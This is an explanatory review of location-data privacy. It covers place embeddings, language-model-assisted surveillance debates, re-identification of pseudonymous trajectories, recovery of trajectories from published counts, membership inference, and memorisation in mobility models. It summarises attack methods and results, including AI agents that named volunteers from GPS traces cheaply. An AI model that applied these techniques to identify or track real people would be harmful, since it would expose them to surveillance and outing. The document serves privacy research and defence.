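The gain was 0.0038 in states left out of the training data. It was only 0.0006 when the researchers trained the model on births up to 2019 and tested it on births in 2020 and 2021. The embedding achieved only 15% of the gain from individual data on income and on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, with a margin of error from 6% to 24%.

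The survey file gave each mother's location only as a state and an urban or rural area, so the researchers averaged the embeddings into 87 coarse locations. All the urban mothers in a state had the same 330 numbers, so the model could not tell them apart. Embeddings for postal codes might have done better, although two neighbours would still have shared one. Depression may also be unusually hard to predict from location, because it occurs everywhere. Income and country of birth often differ sharply between neighbourhoods, so postal-code embeddings could allow better guesses about those. The study is good evidence that coarse embeddings reveal little about one person's health, but much weaker evidence about finer embeddings or other traits.

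The embedding had a clearer effect on which areas received attention. The researchers estimated what would happen if health services followed up the 20% of mothers with the highest predicted risk. With the embedding, the services would find about 5,640 more cases a year among rural mothers, along with about 23,500 more false alarms. When the researchers simulated this policy in other parts of the world, the embedding led to more cases being found among rural mothers but fewer among urban mothers, and the total did not clearly change in almost every region.

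A model that predicts individuals poorly can still be used to target areas. A police force with a fixed number of patrols needs only one score for each district to decide whether to send them to Northside or Harbour. It could not use the embedding to find one person in Northside, because the embedding has no information that separates that person from the neighbours.

### What general-purpose language models add

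General-purpose language models make it easier to combine location data with other records. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, described this change in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Just Security, July 2026). Older intelligence software, such as Palantir's Gotham, typically joined records by a shared identifier like a name or phone number, but a language model can also match records by their content.

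Suppose Mara writes under a pseudonym about her job in Centre and her Tuesday appointment in Harbour. Her posts and the records of 7F3A have no name or number in common, but they describe the same week. A language model might connect them. In the text-based studies Faiza Patel cites, language models matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified some participants in a set of redacted interviews. It is reasonable to infer that models could do the same with trajectories, but those studies did not test this.

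Language models also let people query the data without specialist skills. Google's Earth AI includes an agent, built on its Gemini language model, that takes a question in ordinary words, splits it into steps and chooses the data and models for each. Bell and colleagues give the example of asking which Indian cities have the most vulnerable populations at high risk of flooding. The agent can also train a new model on PDFM embeddings to predict a variable the user names. It works with areas rather than individuals, so its most direct monitoring use would be producing neighbourhood maps like the one described above.

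### Faiza Patel's argument and the replies to it

Faiza Patel's main concern is the US Department of Defense, which in May 2026 announced deals with eight companies to use their AI on its classified networks. The department buys location data and other records about Americans, and does not count this as mass domestic surveillance. She argues that language models make the purchased data more dangerous. Analysts previously had to sort material into categories before they could search it, which limited how many people they could profile. A language model can work directly from reports, transcripts and posts. An analyst can also start with a trait instead of a suspect, for example by searching the data for people likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement.

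She also expects mistakes, and cites a study in which five language models overestimated the probability that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Analysts may trust the answers anyway, particularly if they expect more blame for ignoring a correct warning than for acting on a false one. Someone wrongly flagged could end up on a watchlist that is nearly impossible to challenge.

The ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil-liberties organisations, had raised similar concerns in a March court filing. The filing supported Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the department use its models for mass surveillance of Americans. According to press reports cited in EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, the department wanted permission to collect and analyse bulk commercial data, including locations. The reports suggest that the department was interested in this use, but they don't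 suggest that it has carried out the kind of search Faiza Patel describes.

The department's chief technology officer replied that the law and the department's own policies already forbid mass surveillance of Americans. This does not answer her argument, because she disputes what the department counts as surveillance.

A better argument for buying the data is that they help with legitimate investigations. In *FBI Says Why Get a Warrant When You Have Kash*, Uren (2026) reports that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told senators that purchased data had produced valuable intelligence. Senator Tom Cotton added that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to use them to find child abusers and cartel leaders. Neither gave figures in the remarks Uren quotes, so it is hard to judge how often the data help or whether requiring a warrant would have hindered investigations. Uren accepts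 that agencies sometimes need intrusive powers, but would require a warrant for the FBI because it can use coercive powers against Americans. For foreign intelligence, he thinks clear policies and strong oversight would be enough. The Spokesman-Review notes that officials have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind without open-source data about adversaries, but this is a weaker reason for collecting data on Americans in bulk.

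Benjamin Wittes, the editor of the legal publication Lawfare, questions whether analysis should be restricted at all. Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, was advising Anthropic on its usage policy and wrote four months before Faiza Patel. He points out that "mass surveillance" has no settled meaning in American law and that a broad ban could stop useful work on disease. He would have Anthropic refuse to help with covert bulk collection but let its models analyse data that the government already holds lawfully.

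Wittes's rule would protect epidemiology, but it would not prevent health data from being repurposed. If a health agency openly collects Mara's records during an outbreak and police lawfully obtain them later, nobody has collected anything covertly. The rule would then allow a language model to search the records for her associates. Faiza Patel's argument is strongest in such cases, because the new risk comes from the analysis.

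Another reply is that people still have to do much of the work. Bell and colleagues say that users of Google's agent must be able to ask a well-structured question and assess the answer. Checking answers about individuals can take a lot of effort when the people an agency is looking for are rare. Suppose 50 people in a dataset of 100,000 are planning a violent attack, and a model correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 45 people correctly and about 1,000 wrongly. Investigators would have to check all of them to find the 45, which limits how useful the list is to a careful agency. An agency that acted without checking would be wrong about more than 95% of the people on the list.

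## Identifying people in pseudonymous and aggregated location data

Re-identification means linking a pseudonymous record to a known person. If location records place the code 7F3A near a fire, a police officer still has to find out that 7F3A is Mara. The phone operator can look up the code. A company that has bought the records, or an agency whose request the operator refuses, has to use the records and any other information it has.

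### Why removing names is not enough

Some publishers have replaced real IDs with poorly chosen codes that outsiders could reverse. New York's taxi commission released records of every yellow-cab ride in 2013, and outsiders worked out the real taxi IDs from the codes. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* lists this case alongside Riga's public transport data, where outsiders easily reversed the ticket codes.

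Better codes would have prevented those failures but would not have hidden the places and times. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019) describes how one researcher searched gossip blogs for reports of where and when celebrities had taken cabs, then found the matching rides in the New York data. The records showed where the celebrities had come from or gone to, and how much they had tipped.

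In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues measured how distinctive people's movements are, using 15 months of call records from 1.5 million people. They picked a few points (each a place and a time) at random from one person's trajectory and checked whether anyone else's contained the same ones. Two points singled out about half of the people, and four singled out 95%. Researchers call this share uniqueness, or unicity. It is also high in other kinds of data. Fiore and colleagues report that four purchases singled out 90% of the 1.1 million customers in a set of credit card records.

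### Why coarser data help only slowly

An operator can make records less distinctive by merging neighbouring towers or rounding the times. Suppose it has a million subscribers, and an investigator knows several places and times at which Mara used her phone. In the original data, 1% of subscribers match each point. Doubling the size of the areas raises this to 2%, and doubling it again raises it to 4%. The table shows how many other subscribers would match all the known points, assuming the points are independent.

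| Subscribers who match each point | One point known | Two | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2% | 20,000 | 400 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| 4% | 40,000 | 1,600 | 64 | 2.6 | 0.1 |

With four points, Mara is almost certainly the only match in the original data. After the first doubling, she is still the only match about 85% of the time. After the second, other people usually match too, but if the investigator adds a fifth point, she is again the only match 90% of the time, even though the operator has lost detail about everyone.

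In real data the points are not independent, and people differ. Someone who commutes between two crowded districts loses uniqueness early, while someone with an unusual route keeps it for longer, so the overall decline is more gradual than in the table. When de Montjoye and colleagues coarsened their data in space and time, the results followed this formula:

*ε* = *α* − *x*ᵝ

Here *ε* is the share of people who are unique, *x* is how many times coarser the data are than the original, and *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the data and the number of known points. *β* is only about 0.1. If *α* is 1.95, 95% of people are unique at the original resolution, 88% in data twice as coarse and 69% in data ten times as coarse.

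Very coarse data protect most people from an investigator who knows little. Fiore and colleagues describe a study of 20 million American phone subscribers that used only the places where each phone appeared most often. The top three places singled out 85% of subscribers when the places were antenna sectors, but the top two singled out only 5% when they were ZIP codes. Another American study found that just over 5% of workers had a unique combination of home and work census tracts. The country has more than 100 million workers, so that is over five million people.

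### Whether large datasets hide people

El Emam and colleagues argued that high uniqueness resulted from small datasets. They estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of 20 million.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, measured the risk of re-identification in three months of call records from a million people. Three points singled out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in the full million, so a tenfold increase in size made little difference. They then built a statistical model from a map of cell towers and data on when people use their phones, how often, and how they divide their calls among places. The model closely matched the results up to a million people and predicted that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million.

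Farzanehfar and colleagues also tried El Emam's method on their own data. From a sample of 200,000 people, it predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who is not unique matches exactly one other person, and Farzanehfar and colleagues proved that this assumption always gives the lowest possible estimate.

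The 93% figure is extrapolated to a dataset 60 times larger than the one they had. When they varied the assumptions about phone use, the model's prediction for 20 million people ranged from 43% to 100%. They also calculated a lower bound without the model, using only the fact that uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows. For 60 million people, this bound is 22% with four points and 87% with five. El Emam's 1% therefore looks far too low, though the true figure for a whole country remains uncertain.

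Farzanehfar and colleagues compare their 22% with the 5% risk of re-identification that the United Nations' Centre for Humanitarian Data accepts. In doing so, they treat a unique trajectory as an identified one, but an investigator would still need to find out whose it is.

### From a unique trajectory to a name

In the uniqueness studies, researchers took the known points from the same records they then searched. Fiore and colleagues call this a best case for the attacker that is unlikely in practice. An investigator might see Mara at a bus stop when her phone left no record, or find a post of hers with a slightly wrong location.

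Attacks that match two separate datasets are much less successful. In the largest test that Fiore and colleagues describe, Wang and colleagues compared call records from more than two million people with locations that some of them had shared through two Chinese apps in the same week. Earlier methods identified the right person well under 20% of the time, even with dozens of known points, and Wang and colleagues' own method did so at most 40% of the time. The test also favored the attacker, because everyone in the app data was also in the call records.

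But the outside knowledge is often easy to get. Home addresses appear in public directories, and many people name their employer online. Police usually know a suspect's address already. An investigator can also buy a second dataset. *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of a senior priest who resigned after a radical group outed him by matching his smartphone data with location data from Grindr, a gay dating app.

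Naming the people in location data depends heavily on the directory used to look up their addresses. In an early experiment in 2007, John Krumm estimated the homes of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data and looked up the addresses in a free online phone book. This produced the right name for only about 5% of them. The phone book had no entry for 43% of the drivers' addresses, and the software of the time was poor at turning coordinates into addresses, though both problems have lessened since then.

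### What deep learning and language-model agents change

Much of the recent machine-learning research on this problem concerns trajectory-user linking, in which a model trained on trajectories whose owners are known predicts which of those people produced a new one. *Multi-Relational Knowledge Graph Enhanced Embedding for Trajectory-User Linking* (2026) defines the task as choosing from a set of candidate users. Such a model might identify Mara even if her operator gave her a new code every month, but it could not identify someone whose earlier records were not in its training data.

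Deep learning has improved these models less than comparisons among neural networks suggest. The model in *GCN-TULHOR* (Gupta, Tran and colleagues, 2025) beat the best earlier neural network by 9 to 44 percentage points on a score that gives each user equal weight, but it sometimes only matched the strongest traditional classifiers. An attacker with good data on a fixed set of people could probably have done much of this identification without deep learning.

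*YJMob100K* is a public dataset of location records from 100,000 phone users in Japan. To protect those users, its publishers grouped locations into 500-metre squares and times into half-hours, and withheld the city and the dates. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) worked out the city and the dates from patterns in the data, and found that users' combinations of home and workplace were largely unique. An attacker who can place the squares on a real map can compare them with public records of who lives there, although the map alone does not give anyone's name.

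Language-model agents can identify people by comparing location data with information on the public web. Thees, Müller and Templ tested this on 43 volunteers in Switzerland in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026). For each volunteer, they simulated three weeks of GPS positions around the person's real home and workplace and added invented leisure stops. The agents received only these positions and access to the public web. They correctly named 18 of the 43 people and gave one wrong name. The researchers had searched the web themselves and judged that only 25 of the volunteers could be named, so the agents identified 72% of those. On average, an attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24.

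Thees and colleagues compare this success rate with Krumm's 5%, but the two experiments differ in more than the technology. Krumm used real GPS data, while the Swiss positions were simulated around known addresses. Company websites named 33 of the 43 volunteers, and almost half of the volunteers lived in single-household buildings, where an address nearly identifies the resident. The agents could also check a national register to see how many homes were in each building. Real GPS data might be noisier, although real leisure stops could provide extra clues. Call records would be much harder to work from because they show only which cell tower a phone used.

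The low cost matters more than the exact success rate. At $2.24 each, a thousand attempts would cost $2,240 and take almost none of an analyst's time. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) argues that anonymised records used to be safe because identifying people, though possible, was expensive. In one of its tests, which did not involve location data, a language model identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone. A health agency that gives pseudonymous records to an agent for ordinary analysis may therefore need to check that the agent does not link them to names.

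### Recovering trajectories from published counts

Many operators now publish only counts, such as the number of phones at each tower in each half-hour. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, showed that an attacker can still recover individual trajectories from such counts. The attack uses no outside knowledge of anyone and relies on three habits that most people share: they tend to stay in one place at night, keep moving in the same direction for a while during the day, and repeat their routine from one day to the next. It uses these habits to infer where each phone counted in one half-hour probably was in the next.

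"Trajectory Recovery From Ash" tested an attack that recovers individual trajectories from aggregated location data, using two datasets from a large Chinese city. The recovered location was correct for 91% of half-hours among 15,500 users of a mobile app and 73% among 100,000 customers of a phone operator. The two most common places in a recovered trajectory were enough to distinguish over 95% of the trajectories from the rest. The attack does not produce names, so an attacker would still have to link each trajectory to a person.

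There are reasons to doubt the high accuracy. In a separate test of how the number of users affects the attack, Xu and colleagues report an accuracy of only about 50% for 100,000 users. They also filled gaps in the records by assuming people moved in a straight line at a steady speed. The operator's customers had an average of 261 records for the 336 half-hours in a week, so this method must have supplied at least a fifth of the locations. The attack predicts daytime movement in nearly the same way, which probably made the filled-in locations easier to recover.

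In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt Xu and colleagues' trajectory recovery attack and ran it on public data. On the movements of about 40 people in Beijing, the original method reached at most 41% accuracy and an improved version reached 54%. On 197 taxis in Porto, the improved version reached only 32%. The low accuracy in Beijing is surprising because Xu and colleagues had found small groups easier to attack, with 99% accuracy for 1,000 people. However, the public data needed heavy processing, and taxis do not move like commuters. D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the leak is real but the original results were "over-exaggerated".

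The attack needs complete counts of the same people in every period. Real data rarely meets this condition because phones run out of battery, visitors arrive, and publishers often remove small counts.

Larger areas make trajectories easier to recover but harder to link to a person. When Xu and colleagues replaced antenna sectors with administrative districts, recovery accuracy rose from 73% to 89%, probably because most people stay in one district for most of the day. But the share of trajectories that could be distinguished by their top two places fell from 95% to 62%. An attacker also learns less about each person from a sequence of districts.

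### Detecting whether someone is in an aggregate

Membership inference means working out whether a given person's data was included in a dataset, in this case a table of counts. If the table covers all of an operator's customers, a successful attacker learns only that the person is a customer, but if it contains a health agency's published hourly counts of tuberculosis patients, the attacker learns that the person has tuberculosis.

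Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) carried out the first such study on location counts in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, using data from London's transport network and San Francisco taxis. They trained a classifier to tell whether counts include the target. They scored it by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Their attacker needed other people's data as well as the target's. In one version, the attacker knew the movements of some of the people who might be in the table. In another, the attacker had earlier counts for the same groups and knew which groups had included the target. Companies dismissed the risk because few attackers would have such data. Guan and colleagues removed this requirement by training on artificial trajectories, generated from the published counts, instead of real ones. The attacker in their study needs to know only some of the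 places the target has visited.

| Study | What the attacker knows | People in each table | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | Movements of some people, including the target, in the same period | 100 | Up to 0.83 |
| Pyrgelis and colleagues | Earlier counts for the same groups, and whether the target was in each | 9,500 | Up to 1.0 |
| Guan and colleagues | All of the target's visits | 1,000 | 0.99 |
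| Guan and colleagues | A random tenth of the target's visits | 1,000 | 0.84 |

The last result is the most worrying, because someone could learn a tenth of Mara's visits from her social media posts or by watching her. The publisher in that test had even added enough random noise to the counts to satisfy a weak form of differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can affect a result.

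Even an attack with a high AUC can be wrong about most of the people it flags. The tests included the target in half of the tables, but most people are not in most sensitive groups. An attack with an AUC of 0.99 might flag 95% of the people who are in a table and 5% of those who are not. Suppose the table covers 1,000 tuberculosis patients in a city of a million, and the attacker has no particular reason to think Mara is one of them. If the attack flags her, the chance that she is a patient is still under 2%. If the attacker already thought the chance was 50%, perhaps after seeing her enter the clinic in Harbour, the same result would raise it to 95%.

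## What trained mobility models reveal about people in their training data

Organisations that cannot share location records can sometimes share a model trained on them instead. The recipient gets the model's parameters rather than the records themselves, such as the twelve entries for Mara under the code 7F3A. Whether this protects Mara depends on how much the model has retained about her and how easily someone could extract it.

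Yuan and colleagues built a training method, MoveGCL, on this idea. One organisation trains a model on its own trajectories and passes the model to the next. That organisation uses a frozen copy to generate artificial trajectories for the earlier cities, then continues training the model on a mix of these and its own real ones. The model can learn a new city while retaining what it learned about the old ones, and no organisation shares its real trajectories. In six American cities, the final model's accuracy was within one percentage point of a model trained on all the data at once.

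The paper states that its method ensures "full privacy preservation". However, the method works only if the model can generate realistic trajectories on request for cities it was trained on earlier, and an attacker would want it to generate them for particular people.

### Earlier attacks on trained models

Model inversion infers a model's inputs from its outputs. Atrey, Shenoy and Jensen (2021), in *Preserving Privacy in Personalized Models for Distributed Mobile Services*, tried it on next-location models built from a university's Wi-Fi records. They trained a general model on 200 students, then adapted a separate copy to each of 100 others, as an app might to personalise its predictions. The attacker was the app's provider, who could query a student's model but not see the student's records.

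In this attack, the provider knows a student's current location and tries to infer the building they visited before it. The provider enters possible earlier stops into the model and picks those that make the known location most probable, giving extra weight to buildings the student often visits. The true building was among the top three picks in about 78% of cases, and the fastest effective version took about 24 seconds per student. Some of this accuracy comes from people's tendency to spend most of their time in one place, so an attacker who knew a student's usual buildings could often have guessed correctly without the model.

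Membership inference, which Pyrgelis and colleagues had tested on published counts, also works on trained models. In *Where Have You Been?* (2023), Cai, Zhang and colleagues attacked three models that recommend the next place to visit. They trained the models on New York check-ins from about 1,000 Foursquare users and 1,400 Gowalla users. The models take a user code and recent places as input, so an attacker can query them about one person.

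Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the training data included Mara's visit to the clinic. The attacker trains 64 similar models on data that include the visit and 64 on data that do not, then looks at the score that the target model gives the clinic for Mara. The test compares how likely that score, *s*, would be in each group:

*Λ* = *p*(*s* | visit included) / *p*(*s* | visit left out)

If the scores are normally distributed in both groups, with means of 3 in the first and 1 in the second and a standard deviation of 1 in each, a score of 2.5 gives *Λ* = 2.7. A model trained on the visit is then 2.7 times as likely to produce that score as a model that wasn't. The attack did clearly better than guessing on both datasets and worked better for single places than for whole trajectories.

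Cai and colleagues also extracted places directly, which takes much less preparation. They entered a user's code with each of 50 random places and averaged the model's scores. The models tended to return a person's most common place almost regardless of the input. In a check on ten users, 32.5% of such queries returned that place, although it made up 18.7% of those users' data. Against one model trained on the Foursquare data, the attack found the most-visited place of about 30% of users, while a random guess would find it for well under 0.1%.

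### Why movement differs from text

The standard test for memorisation comes from research on language models. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues planted an invented secret, such as a random ID number, in a model's training text. After training, they checked whether the model gave that number a higher probability than other numbers of the same form. The number doesn't help the model write good sentences, so an unusually high probability is clear evidence of memorisation.

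Kouam and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails for movement, where the model has to learn from the same facts that need protection. To predict where Mara will be at nine in the morning, a model has to learn something about where people like her work. If it assigns a high probability to her workplace, it could have memorised her data or learned how commuters generally behave. Every trajectory also belongs to a real person, so a few planted secrets cannot represent the risk to everyone.

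Random alternatives are also a poor comparison. A list of random places would have Mara jumping across the city every half-hour, so any reasonable model would give her real trajectory a higher probability, even if it had not been trained on that trajectory.

Kouam and colleagues ran the original test with one planted trajectory and 10,000 random ones. The results did not consistently match their findings for real people. A developer who used only this standard test could therefore wrongly conclude that a mobility model was safe.

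### How the 2026 audit measures memorisation

The audit by Kouam and colleagues, accepted for the 2026 computer-security conference CCS, compares each training trajectory with a reference set of similar trajectories that the model has not seen. What counts as similar depends on what the model may legitimately learn, so the audit treats three risks separately.

| Risk | What the model may learn | Reference set |
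|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance and direction of each move | Trajectories with a similar pattern of moves, in other places |
| Home-work pairs | The home area and the usual commuting distance, or the same for the workplace | Trajectories with a similar home area and commuting distance |
| Short segments | The rest of the trajectory | The same trajectory with a four-hour window changed |

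For the first two risks, the researchers sorted trajectories into 2,000 clusters by pattern. They trained the model on the most central trajectory in each cluster and used the others as references. If a cluster had too few references, they added the nearest trajectories from other clusters until there were at least 100. For short segments, they replaced a window with the person's behaviour at the same time on another day, put its places in a different order, or kept the person in one place throughout.

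The audit then calculates three measures for a training trajectory *T* with reference set *R*:

exposure(*T*) = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank(*T*)

preference(*T*) = rank(*T*) / |*R*|

magnitude(*T*) = *L*(*T*) − average *L* over *R*

|*R*| is the number of references. *L* is a score that rises with the probability the model gives a trajectory (the negative of its log-perplexity), and the trajectory with the highest score has rank 1. High exposure and low preference both indicate memorisation, as does a magnitude above zero.

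The table works these out for 100 references whose scores average −2.0. The scores in the second column are invented.

| Rank among 100 | Score of the training trajectory | Exposure | Preference | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | −1.2 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 0.8 |
| 10th | −1.6 | 3.32 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| 50th | −2.0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |

By Kouam and colleagues' formulas, exposure is −log₂(preference), so the two contain the same information on different scales. They nevertheless say that preference allows fair comparisons between people whose reference sets differ in size, while exposure does not. Preference is easier to read because its highest value is always 1. Magnitude adds information, since a trajectory can rank first by a wide or tiny margin.

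### How much the models memorised

The researchers used three public datasets: phone records from Shenzhen and Shanghai, and YJMob100K, the Japanese data in 500-metre squares. They cut the records into three-day trajectories with one location per half-hour, and trained each model on 2,000 of them. They tested seven model variants but gave the most detailed results for one, a recurrent network that works from the past 24 hours. Its results for location memorisation were:

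| Dataset | Correct first guesses | Trajectories in the top tenth of their reference ranking | Median exposure | Trajectories with magnitude above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 89.7% | 67% | 4.19 | 99.4% |
| Shanghai | 73.2% | 21.8% | 1.79 | 87.1% |
| Japan | 18.2% | 88.9% | 5.64 | 99.95% |

If training on a trajectory made no difference and the references were a perfect match, about 10% of trajectories would fall in the top tenth. The share is higher in all three datasets, at twice that level for Shanghai and almost nine times for Japan. Overfitting, in which a model fits its training data at the expense of accuracy on new data, does not explain the result, because the model's errors on new data were still falling when training ended.

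These figures probably overstate how much the model retained about individuals. The references repeat the training trajectory's pattern of moves in other places, and any useful model has to learn which places people visit. The Japanese data have 30,785 squares, about 15 for every training trajectory, so many references probably include squares that rarely or never appeared in the training data. The model would give those references a low probability even if it had retained nothing about any particular person. The training trajectories were also the most central in their clusters, which may make them easier to predict than the rest.

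Comparing models trained with and without the same trajectory, as Cai and colleagues did, would separate these effects from memorisation. The home-work results avoid part of the problem because their references share a home area or workplace with the training trajectory. In the Shenzhen data, memorisation was weaker for home-work pairs than for locations.

Short segments showed the least memorisation. Preference was mostly between 0.6 and 1.0, so the model usually gave the altered versions a higher probability than the real trajectory. This is weaker evidence against memorisation than it appears, because one kind of alteration keeps the person in the same place for four hours, which is very easy to predict. Some people's segments still had high exposure between 8 and 11 in the morning or late in the evening, when many people are travelling, but this pattern was weak or absent in several of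 the other models.

### Which people and which models

In all three datasets, the models memorised people with regular habits most, meaning those who spend long periods in one place and keep returning to the same few locations. In Shenzhen, the most routine-bound tenth of trajectories mostly had a preference below 0.1, while the trajectories of people who often explored new places had much higher values. Data preparation may have added to this pattern. The researchers filled gaps at night with each person's usual home and gaps in working hours with their usual workplace, which makes people look more regular than they are.

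Cai and colleagues also found that trajectories were easier to extract for people who had visited fewer different places. Their membership attacks, by contrast, worked best on places that few other people visited and on trajectories that crossed few others. An attacker could get a model to repeat Mara's routine commute between Northside and Centre, and could also confirm her visit to a little-used clinic.

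The next table gives the Shenzhen location memorisation results for all seven variants. An average preference of about 0.5 would indicate no memorisation.

| Model | Correct first guesses | Average preference |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain using the last two places | 91.3% | 0.25 |
| Recurrent network, 24 hours of history | 89.7% | 0.10 |
| Recurrent network, 72 hours of history | 90.0% | 0.07 |
| DeepMove, with attention to earlier days | 92.7% | 0.28 |
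| DeepMove, with averaged history and a user code | 92.4% | 0.22 |
| LSTPM, combining long-term and recent habits | 86.5% | 0.32 |
| Graph-Flashback, using a network of moves between places | 32.0% | 0.05 |

Kouam and colleagues emphasise that Graph-Flashback has the strongest memorisation although it is very small, representing each place by ten numbers, compared with 500 in the other neural networks. But they also trained it at a much higher learning rate and without regularisation, a common safeguard against overfitting, so its size may not explain its memorisation. Its predictions are also so poor that few developers would use it.

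The Markov chain, which is not a neural network, is better evidence that a simple model can memorise. It stores how often people who went from one place to another then went to each possible next place. If Mara was the only person in the training data to go from N4 to C2 and then to H1, those counts include her trip. Anyone who enters N4 and C2 could see H1 among the possible next places.

The most accurate model, DeepMove with attention, memorised less than either recurrent network. At least in Shenzhen, a developer could have reduced memorisation without losing accuracy by choosing DeepMove over a recurrent network.

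Kouam and colleagues also report that accuracy is lower where memorisation is higher. Part of this correlation follows from their method. They measured accuracy on the reference trajectories, and they calculated the magnitude of memorisation as the gap between the training trajectory's score and the average score of those same references. Poor predictions for the references therefore tend to raise the magnitude, regardless of what the model has memorised.

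### From memorisation to extraction

A high memorisation score does not show that anyone could recover the trajectory, so Kouam and colleagues simulated two attacks. In one, the attacker knows the first 6, 12 or 24 hours of a three-day trajectory and uses the model to generate the rest, keeping the five most probable versions at each step. In the other, the attacker knows only where a person lives, assumes that the person is at home until 6 a.m., uses the model to predict the rest of the day, and looks for the workplace among the predictions.

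In Shanghai, the true answer generally ranked higher for people the model had memorised more. The link was weaker in Shenzhen and Japan, and in the workplace attack it almost disappeared in some cases. Kouam and colleagues conclude that memorised patterns are "easy to extract", but they report only how highly the true answers ranked, not how many trajectories an attacker would recover. Cai and colleagues' recovery of 30% of most-visited places is more concrete evidence that extraction can work, though it involved single places and a model that accepts user codes.

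A correct prediction can also have more than one explanation. Suppose police enter Mara's movements up to five o'clock on Tuesday and the model correctly predicts that she went to the clinic next. The model may have memorized her visit, or it may have inferred it from her earlier movements and the habits of other people who go from Centre to Harbour in the evening. Both expose her, but they need different remedies, because retraining the model without her records would prevent the first and have little effect on the second.

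### Whether sharing a model is safer

Yuan and colleagues tested the privacy of their own model, which they trained on 120,000 trajectories per city. They had it generate a new trajectory from each real one in a sample, and over 95% of the new trajectories matched no real trajectory at more than half of the points. They then tried to tell which real trajectories had been in the training data, and succeeded about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

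The attack was weak, however. It considered only how closely a generated trajectory matched the real one, and counted a point as a match only if both the place and the time were identical. It ignored the probabilities the model gives to each place, which the attack by Cai and colleagues relies on. The result shows that the model resists a simple attack, but it is little evidence that the model would resist a skilled attacker.

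Their third test estimated *ε*, the number that differential privacy uses to limit how much the training data can affect an output. A smaller *ε* means less effect. In every city, three quarters of the sampled trajectories had estimates below about 2.6, which they consider acceptable. But the average was higher than the 75th percentile in all six cities, so a minority must have had very large values, and a privacy guarantee has to cover everyone. In New York, the figures imply an average of at least 10 for the most exposed quarter. At an *ε* of 10, including a person's data could make some outputs about 22,000 times more likely.

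Even so, a model usually reveals less than the records behind it. Someone with pseudonymous records can read every trajectory in full and usually needs only a few known points to pick out one person's trajectory. Someone with only the model needs a starting point for each person, such as a home address or a user code, and gets back guesses that may be wrong. MoveGCL does not use codes for individual users, so the attack that finds a person's most-visited place would not work on it in its published form.

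The risk also depends on how the owner shares the model. Yuan and colleagues have published theirs, so anyone can run it as often as they like, without the non-disclosure agreement that real trajectories usually require. A model that reveals less about each person than a dataset does could still do more harm if far more people can access it.

A model's owner can watch for misuse and withdraw access if the model stays on the owner's servers and users can only send it queries. Limiting the number of queries would help little, since Cai and colleagues needed only 50 to find a person's most-visited place and about 1,000 to extract a sequence of four places. Atrey and colleagues altered the model's outputs to give nearly all the probability to the first choice without changing the order of the predictions. This reduced leakage by up to 75% in their tests, but it would not stop someone who had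 the model file and could remove the alteration.

None of the defences that Cai and colleagues tried stopped all of their attacks without a large loss of accuracy, and private training cut the share of correct top-ten predictions from 71% to 5%. Kouam and colleagues suggest adding more noise during training for the people whom a model is most likely to memorise, but have not tested this. They also call for mandatory audits before deployment. The time required is not much of an objection, as building the reference sets took between 6 and 70 minutes for each dataset and type of memorisation, and developers can reuse the sets for other models.

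Cai and colleagues describe an employee who uses a model to recover information after the legal period for keeping the data has ended. The European Data Protection Board does not treat a model trained on personal data as automatically anonymous, so an agency that keeps such a model may still have legal duties towards the people whose data trained it.

The evidence comes mostly from small models. Kouam and colleagues trained on 2,000 trajectories, while Han and colleagues used up to a million for their foundation model. With more data, more people share each place and route, which should make any one person harder to pick out. But larger models can store more detail, so the overall effect is uncertain. Kouam and colleagues did not test language models that predict movements without training on location records.

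For the many health uses that need only a flow table, sharing a mobility prediction model would add a risk and bring no benefit.

### What is known about place embeddings

No published audit appears to have tested whether place embeddings, such as those from Google's PDFM, leak information about individuals. Google's only evidence that its embeddings protect privacy is how it prepares the inputs. For the 2024 version, Agarwal and colleagues counted a search phrase in a postal code only if people had searched for it at least 20 times in a month. They then kept the 1,000 most widespread phrases, each of which appeared in more than 700 postal codes. They had no search data for areas smaller than three square kilometres or with fewer than 1,000 residents.

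Bell and colleagues say that the later change from search phrases to broader topics further improves privacy, and Muslim and colleagues describe the inputs as privacy-preserving. These measures make it unlikely that an embedding contains a rare search by one person, but nobody seems to have tested these precautions by attacking the finished embeddings.

Research on other kinds of embedding gives some reason to check what trained mobility models reveal. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) warned that embeddings can reveal sensitive facts that are hard to see in the original data, such as who wrote an anonymous comment. *Semantic Leakage from Image Embeddings* (2026) showed that an attacker can infer what a picture contains from its embedding, without reconstructing the picture. The leak arises because similar pictures have similar embeddings, which also makes the embeddings useful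 for search. Cai and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ding and colleagues on leakage from trajectory embeddings, each of which summarises a single trajectory.

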